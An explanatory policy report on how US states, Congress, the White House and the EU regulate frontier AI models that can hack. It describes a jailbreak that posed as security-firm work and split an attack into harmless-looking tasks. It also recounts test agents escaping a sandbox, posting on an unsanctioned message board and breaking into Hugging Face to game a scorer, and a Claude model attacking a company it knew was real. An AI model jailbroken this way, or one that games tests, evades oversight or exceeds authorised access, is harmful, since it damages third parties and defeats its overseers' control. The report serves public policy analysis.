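# Regulating AI Hacking Capabilities: Safety Rules and the Speed of Deployment

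## AI systems that can hack, and how they became a matter for law

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write prose, answer questions and program computers. Several US laws define the class as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The newest of these models can also break into computer systems with little human help, which makes them useful to the people who protect such systems but dangerous if they are misused or escape human control. Governments are deciding what, if anything, the law should require of the companies that build them, such as reporting incidents or testing models before release. Some of these requirements would delay a model's release, holding up the defenders who want to use it as well as the company that sells it.

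### How a model hacks

Nearly all software contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets someone break a system's security, and an exploit is a working method for taking advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had no time to fix. An intrusion usually takes several steps. The attacker gets in through one flaw, collects passwords or other credentials inside, and uses them to get further into the system.

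A model's cyber capability is its ability to find security flaws, turn them into working attacks, or carry out an intrusion. Answering questions about hacking is a small part of this. The larger part came when developers began to run models as agents, which repeatedly take an action with software tools, read the result and choose the next action, with only occasional human input.

Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. Developers use safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring intended to stop a released model from helping with attacks, but these have trouble telling defenders from attackers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion into its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff had more than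 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first gave them to leading commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the requests, because material from a real attack looks much the same whoever submits it. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run it and nobody can recall it. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards. But its experience means that a rule demanding stricter filters will also shut out some defenders unless it gives them a way to prove who they are.

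### Misuse: the GTG-1002 campaign

A model with these skills can cause harm through misuse, when a person directs it to do harm, or through loss of control, when it takes harmful actions that neither its developer nor its user asked for or authorised. The two call for different remedies. Filters on requests and checks on customers work against misuse but do little against loss of control, where there may be no bad request to filter and no customer to check.

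The standard example of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and holds with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets, then used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for most of the remaining work, from surveying the victims' systems to sorting the stolen data by intelligence value.

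Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got round this with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into pieces that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes inventing credentials or reporting public information as a secret discovery.

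All of this rests on Anthropic's account of its own product, and no outsider has the same view of the logs. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, suggests that the method spread. The operators it describes include a hacktivist with stolen access keys, criminals seeking money, and a state espionage service. Each ran campaigns against many victims that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is. The only case involving Anthropic's most powerful lines, Fable and Mythos, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities and involved no hacking. Less powerful models were enough for the attackers, so a law that covered only the most powerful models would have missed these attacks.

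### Loss of control: the Hugging Face breach

The intrusion that Hugging Face was investigating in July 2026 came from a test that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running on its own models to measure how well they could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the model must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI's research network.

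Trouble with that server had begun two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another there on 12 May, and the notes grew into an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had found a way through the server to the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this at about the same time. OpenAI's longer technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Responding staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. The security team closed the routes it knew about, which also wiped the board, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know at that point that the board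 existed.

On 8 July agents rebuilt the board and got back onto the internet through another flaw in the same server. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR, which evaluates AI models, later studied the logs with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

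On 10 July one of the agents found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July the agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

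Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to the police. The alert that prompted OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own model on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

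OpenAI and METR each published a report on 26 August. They agree that no person directed the attack and that it grew out of attempts to cheat on a test. They differ somewhat on what the agents were after. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement that the agents were looking for test solutions in Hugging Face's database, while METR concluded from the logs that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a general way to produce correct flags within hours, but they had also read the published description of ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing, even on the test.

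METR also found that agents joined in although their reasoning registered that the attack lay outside their task. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, and then set the goal of a solution against that. OpenAI named four patterns of behaviour behind the incident:

- the agents sought reward by unintended means;
- they hardly ever gave up, even on tasks that could not be done (93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved);
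- they communicated where they had no permission to;
- they took over goals from one another.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and conceded that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

These reports are fairly reliable on how the agents behaved. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts, and METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, and there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR itself calls often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, says in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning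 and collaboration* that they did not examine whether the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were any good. The events of May, when a team first noticed the board, were also out of scope, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of all these matters.

### Anthropic's three test breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. In each case, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test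 environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage. It took credentials from a company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further in. An internal research model scanned some 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

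Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure in the models, because Claude used access that had been left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of their isolation. That is fair to the internal model but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which came to recognise in all four relevant runs that the company was real and carried on each time. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. The techniques were elementary, such as guessing weak passwords, so a model does not need exceptional skill to do this kind of harm.

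### Astra and the Critical level

While these inquiries were under way, OpenAI was preparing a stronger model. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. On 1 September it settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra as the first model that the company places at the Critical cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities and decides what protections they need. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

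- it can find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them, in many well-protected real-world critical systems, without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI based the judgement on test scores and on expert-led work in which Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. To guard against misuse, the company then trained the model to refuse more attack requests. It also added monitoring that can stop the model's own unauthorised actions. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the July breach, and held back certain larger runs for longer.

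OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), and at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In a staged release like this one, selected defenders or testers get a model, or its most sensitive functions, before the public does. OpenAI had written the threshold, run the assessment and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Much of the debate among legislators is about whether a company should be able to decide all of that alone.

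### What a law could require, and when

A law whose duties begin when a model is released would have covered the misuse cases, in which attackers used models that Anthropic already offered to customers, but not the Hugging Face breach. The model that drove most of that attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate, and was also running in an internal test. Anthropic's own incidents also arose in testing, one of them with an internal research model. Developers run such tests to find out which safeguards a model needs before release, so a law that requires more testing creates more opportunities for such accidents unless it also covers how developers contain the tests.

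A bill drafted soon after a breach can still fail to cover that kind of incident. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. Whether the reporting laws already in force in some states covered the breach is a separate question.

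The tools under debate, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest, are these:

- voluntary testing, in which developers let government or outside experts examine a model because they choose to;
- published safety plans, in which a developer must state how it will manage severe risks and then keep to what it has stated;
- incident reports, which a developer must send to a public body when a system has caused serious harm or could have;
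- pre-release review, in which a government body examines a model before the developer may release it;
- halt powers, under which an official can order a developer to restrict a model or shut it down;
- liability, which lets those whom a system harms recover their losses from the company responsible;
- slowing development, whether by a law or by an agreement that holds back the building of stronger models.

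### Where US lawmaking stands

By the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted no general mandate for frontier models. In September, two months after the breach, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president, Donald Trump, still opposed to regulation. Federal measures were voluntary. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that the White House had shared the outline of a voluntary security framework with a handful of companies but had not published the details. It also reported that OpenAI was by then lobbying Congress for mandatory national requirements, and that California had just enacted two laws on independent assessment and auditing, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029.

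The elections of 3 November changed the prospects for AI legislation. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) puts the result at no fewer than 259 House seats for Democrats to 173 for Republicans, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines two issues, and anger over data centres may account for much of it.

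Several bills are pending, but none is close to passage. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House. It provides for incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and, according to Lau and colleagues, may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. The AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

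The new majorities will need some Republican support to pass laws, and there are signs that they may get it on narrow questions. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. In the Senate, ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 votes, four more than the majority's 56. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told reporters that he hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

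## The case for voluntary cooperation without licensing

The White House and much of the AI industry want officials and frontier model developers to cooperate voluntarily. Under this approach, officials may examine a model early and ask for changes, but the developer makes the final decision. Under a licensing system, a company could not release a model until an official had approved it.

The industry is divided over regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a flurry of calls for regulation from the largest developers and pushback from some competitors. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has cautioned against fear-driven messaging and warned that countries could fall behind if they don't use AI, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

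### The reasons against a licence

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue first that licensing would delay defenders. If a hospital has to wait a month for a model to be approved, the flaws that the model could help it find in its own software stay open for that month. Supporters would rather get models to defenders quickly and cheaply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the company agreed in September 2026 to waive its licence fee for federal, state, local and tribal governments, halve their usage charges, and give more support to the people who defend public systems.

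Developers have also shown caution without a law. In April Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before others got it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The limited release also suited Anthropic commercially, and it is poor evidence of what a less careful developer would do.

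The next argument is that government moves too slowly to keep up with AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that he had expected Congress to set basic rules after he testified in 2023, and that it hasn't partly because the technology changes too fast. Agencies have the same trouble. In the two months that officials took to design the voluntary framework, OpenAI negotiated with the government over GPT-5.6 and announced the model's wide release. But the government caused part of the agencies' weakness. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a directive that curbed CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that had become the main federal tester of AI models. OpenAI later asked the administration to put that department's specialists at the centre of any cyber testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta,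 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

Supporters also expect licensing to favour incumbents, since a large company can absorb the cost of an application more easily than a small one. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that David Sacks, whom Trump made his AI and crypto czar, has accused advocates of AI regulation of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that companies bend rules to their own advantage. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against rules that give the leading companies a "moat". The worry is reasonable, because the companies now asking for rules are the ones best able to comply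 with them, though it applies less to rules that spare small firms.

Opponents of licensing also argue that rivals, especially in China, will not pause while American companies wait for approval, and that hacking is already a crime whatever tool the hacker uses.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the signing. He said he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that he also didn't want to risk the country's lead over China, and that the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews before dropping the idea. The website Tech Jack Solutions gives a more detailed account, but on thinner evidence, and the White House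 hasn't confirmed any of it. It says the original draft included a mandatory 90-day review, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for 14 days, and Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied Trump before he withdrew the order.

The order Trump eventually signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes review voluntary for developers and limits it to 30 days.

Section 2, on defence, requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a vulnerability clearinghouse with companies that choose to join. It will coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't interfere with one another's work, check that the flaws are real, decide which need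 repair first, and distribute the patches. This could matter a good deal if many organisations use models to search the same software and swamp its maintainers with reports. The law firm Ropes & Gray cautions that a subpoena could later expose what companies share with the clearinghouse, and advises them to check that a 2015 law on sharing security information protects them.

Section 3 of the order sets up the review of models. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates these models after consulting other officials. The order therefore classifies models by what they can do, rather than by how much computing went into training them, as several US laws do. The drawback, as Ropes & Gray points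 out, is that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will qualify, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

The same section provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
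- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The order's 30-day period ends at the release to trusted partners, which in a staged release comes before the public release. Press reports often describe it as a period before public release. The order sets no interval between the two releases, so a developer could comply fully and give partners a head start of a day or of months. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still comply.

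The access period counts back from a planned release, so it does not clearly apply to a model that the developer intends to keep in-house, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A developer could still ask the NSA to assess such a model, but the order sets no date for handing it over.

Section 3 ends with the clause that matters most to opponents of licensing. It provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause applies only to Section 3, so Congress can still create a licence and officials keep the powers they hold under other laws. The government issued an order concerning Anthropic's Fable 5 ten days later.

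Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers illegally. It relies on existing statutes against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. Prosecution works best against misuse by people whom American prosecutors can reach. The operators of GTG-1002, whom Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored, are probably out of reach. The federal computer crime statute also mostly punishes intentional or knowing acts, and no person decided to break in during the Hugging Face breach. Ropes & Gray still advise companies that run agents to consider whether the agents' behaviour could count as exceeding authorised access under that statute, though the Supreme Court has read it narrowly.

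### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the early August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the finished framework with a group of companies and told them it would not publish the text.

Outsiders know about the contents from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose parameters the developer doesn't release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration review each model. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.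 Companies were reportedly encouraged to submit models as close to release as possible.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the limits on access as applying to the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework restricts some internal use of unreleased models, which the executive order doesn't mention. However, a reviewer who first sees a model when it is ready for launch can say little about the risks the developer took while training and testing it, and by then the developer has a release date to protect.

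The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). According to Nolan, some American developers of open models fear that customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

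Critics with different outlooks object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only the companies know what is in it. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency that the public can question. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies officials haven't briefed may not opt in because they know too little about the terms.

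Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark than for the rest of the review process. If the tests were published, attackers could learn which techniques work, and developers could train a model to score below the threshold. Neither risk justifies withholding who reviews a model, how long the review takes or what happens when officials and the developer disagree. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

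### Who has taken part

OpenAI appears to be the only company to have confirmed that one of its models was reviewed under the August framework. Altman said in early September that the administration had reviewed Astra. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quotes him as saying that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the companies that know the framework's details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, but knowing them doesn't mean a company has submitted a model. CBS News reported on 10 September that neither the companies nor the administration had to publish results or say whether a company had taken part. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that has said nothing took part.

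Some AI companies had also cooperated before the framework. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements to let the government test their models, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By late June, the White House was pressing Meta to submit models, as OpenAI, Google and others had done, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

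It is hard to know how free these choices were. In June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and it did. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that he called the process "very productive" after the wide release was agreed. Companies also know that the government can hurt them in other ways. Khaleej Times reports that the government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

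Ropes & Gray expect that a voluntary scheme with wide participation will tend to become a standard that every company has to meet. Developers could then face something close to a licence without the protections that usually come with one, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. By its own terms, the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

### The White House Accord

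On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump now prefers for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
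- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord goes further than the June order by covering training, so its first layer applies to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which the order's pre-release review would probably have missed. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass an audit after very different checks.

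Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. It does acknowledge that Congress might eventually turn its measures into law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentator's newsletter, is much harsher. It says the accord is 308 words long with no deadlines or penalties, and argues that the signatories already do everything it lists. If Congress adopts that list, the newsletter argues, the signatories will have written their own rules, and smaller developers will have to pay for structures that the large ones already have. On this view, a voluntary accord can entrench incumbents just as a licence can.

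Some companies have since made wider promises. In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. Companies that join agree to some independent testing, early warnings, and shutting systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody has yet made clear how the commitments will be enforced.

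### The letter against Utah's bill

The White House has opposed much lighter measures than licensing, such as Utah's HB 286, which did not make any developer wait for approval. The bill, written by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, a child protection plan. The bill also required safety incidents to be reported to a state office within 15 days and gave whistleblowers a right to sue.

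On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), which takes the quotation from The Next Web, reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Platformer describes similar pressure on Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee.

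The administration's other aim, replacing state laws with a single national standard, explains this letter better than the case against licensing does. The case against licensing explains little here because a published plan doesn't keep a model from defenders, and HB 286 put its heaviest duties on the largest companies. But Congress has not passed a national standard, so when a state bill fails, often only the voluntary commitments remain.

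### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic replaced the old structure with documents it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

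Anthropic didn't need anyone's consent to make the change. Consumer law gives voluntary promises a little force because the FTC can pursue companies that deceive the public. It is now investigating several AI developers. But a company faces much less legal risk of this kind if it openly rewrites a promise before breaking it.

Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that commitments should change as people learn more. Anthropic first published its policy in 2023, well before models could carry out most of an intrusion, and a law passed that year might have required the wrong tests. Companies can also tighten their rules quickly. After the July breach, OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring within weeks, while the AI Kill Switch Act did not cover incidents in structured testing.

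That reply fits OpenAI's response better than Anthropic's change. Anthropic's new condition depends on how far ahead of its competitors the company is, which has nothing to do with how dangerous its model is. The company can fairly argue that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and the public would be no safer. But that argument supports a rule binding every developer at least as well as it supports leaving each of them to decide.

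## The case for binding duties without prior approval

Supporters of a middle position want the law to hold developers to their safety plans without making them wait for government approval. A developer would have to publish a plan for managing severe risks, follow it, assess each new model and, in some versions, undergo outside audits. Such a law lets a company weaken its plan, as Anthropic did with its policy in February 2026, but the company has to explain the change publicly, and the state can fine it for breaking the revised plan.

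These duties are attractive mainly because they take little time. The developer can do most of the work while building the model and publish its report on release day, so the duties need not delay defenders' access to the model.

Supporters also argue that governments know too little to write stricter rules well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November review of California's law published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure duties are meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. That works only if companies disclose something informative and legislators act on it.

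### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It also forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers needed no permit, but a court could later decide that one had misjudged the risk.

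Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that a threshold based on cost and size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

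Newsom's first objection has held up fairly well for misuse, since most of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report did not use its most powerful models. His second objection is weaker for hacking, because a general-purpose model keeps its hacking ability in every setting. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, before any customer had used them.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) first outlined the approach that Ziosi calls "trust but verify". Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get the means to check. Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

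### The state laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that, unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't focus on making companies liable for harm. It also drops SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

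Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing a new one. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

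The company must then do what the plan says. It has to review the plan every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Roughly every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who report dangers and requires companies to report serious incidents.

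SB 53 therefore covers models that a developer does not release, which the federal executive order of June 2026 largely leaves out. But it defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach did far less harm than that. A company could comply with a plan that treated break-ins like that one as minor, although precautions against a large attack would often stop a small one too.

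The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban, brought the duties close to California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Both states ended up requiring companies to disclose their plans and follow them, instead of limiting how dangerous a model may be.

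Neither law makes a developer hire an outside auditor. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which introduces annual independent audits of compliance from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). California has since added its own laws on independent assessment and auditing. On 18 November, the state recommended new legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). In Utah, Doug Fiefia told a panel that he plans to bring back the bill that the White House called unfixable (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

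### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act places similar duties on companies that put "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" on the EU market. It presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate others. Since 2 August 2025, these companies have had to test such models (including by attacking them as an adversary would), assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents.

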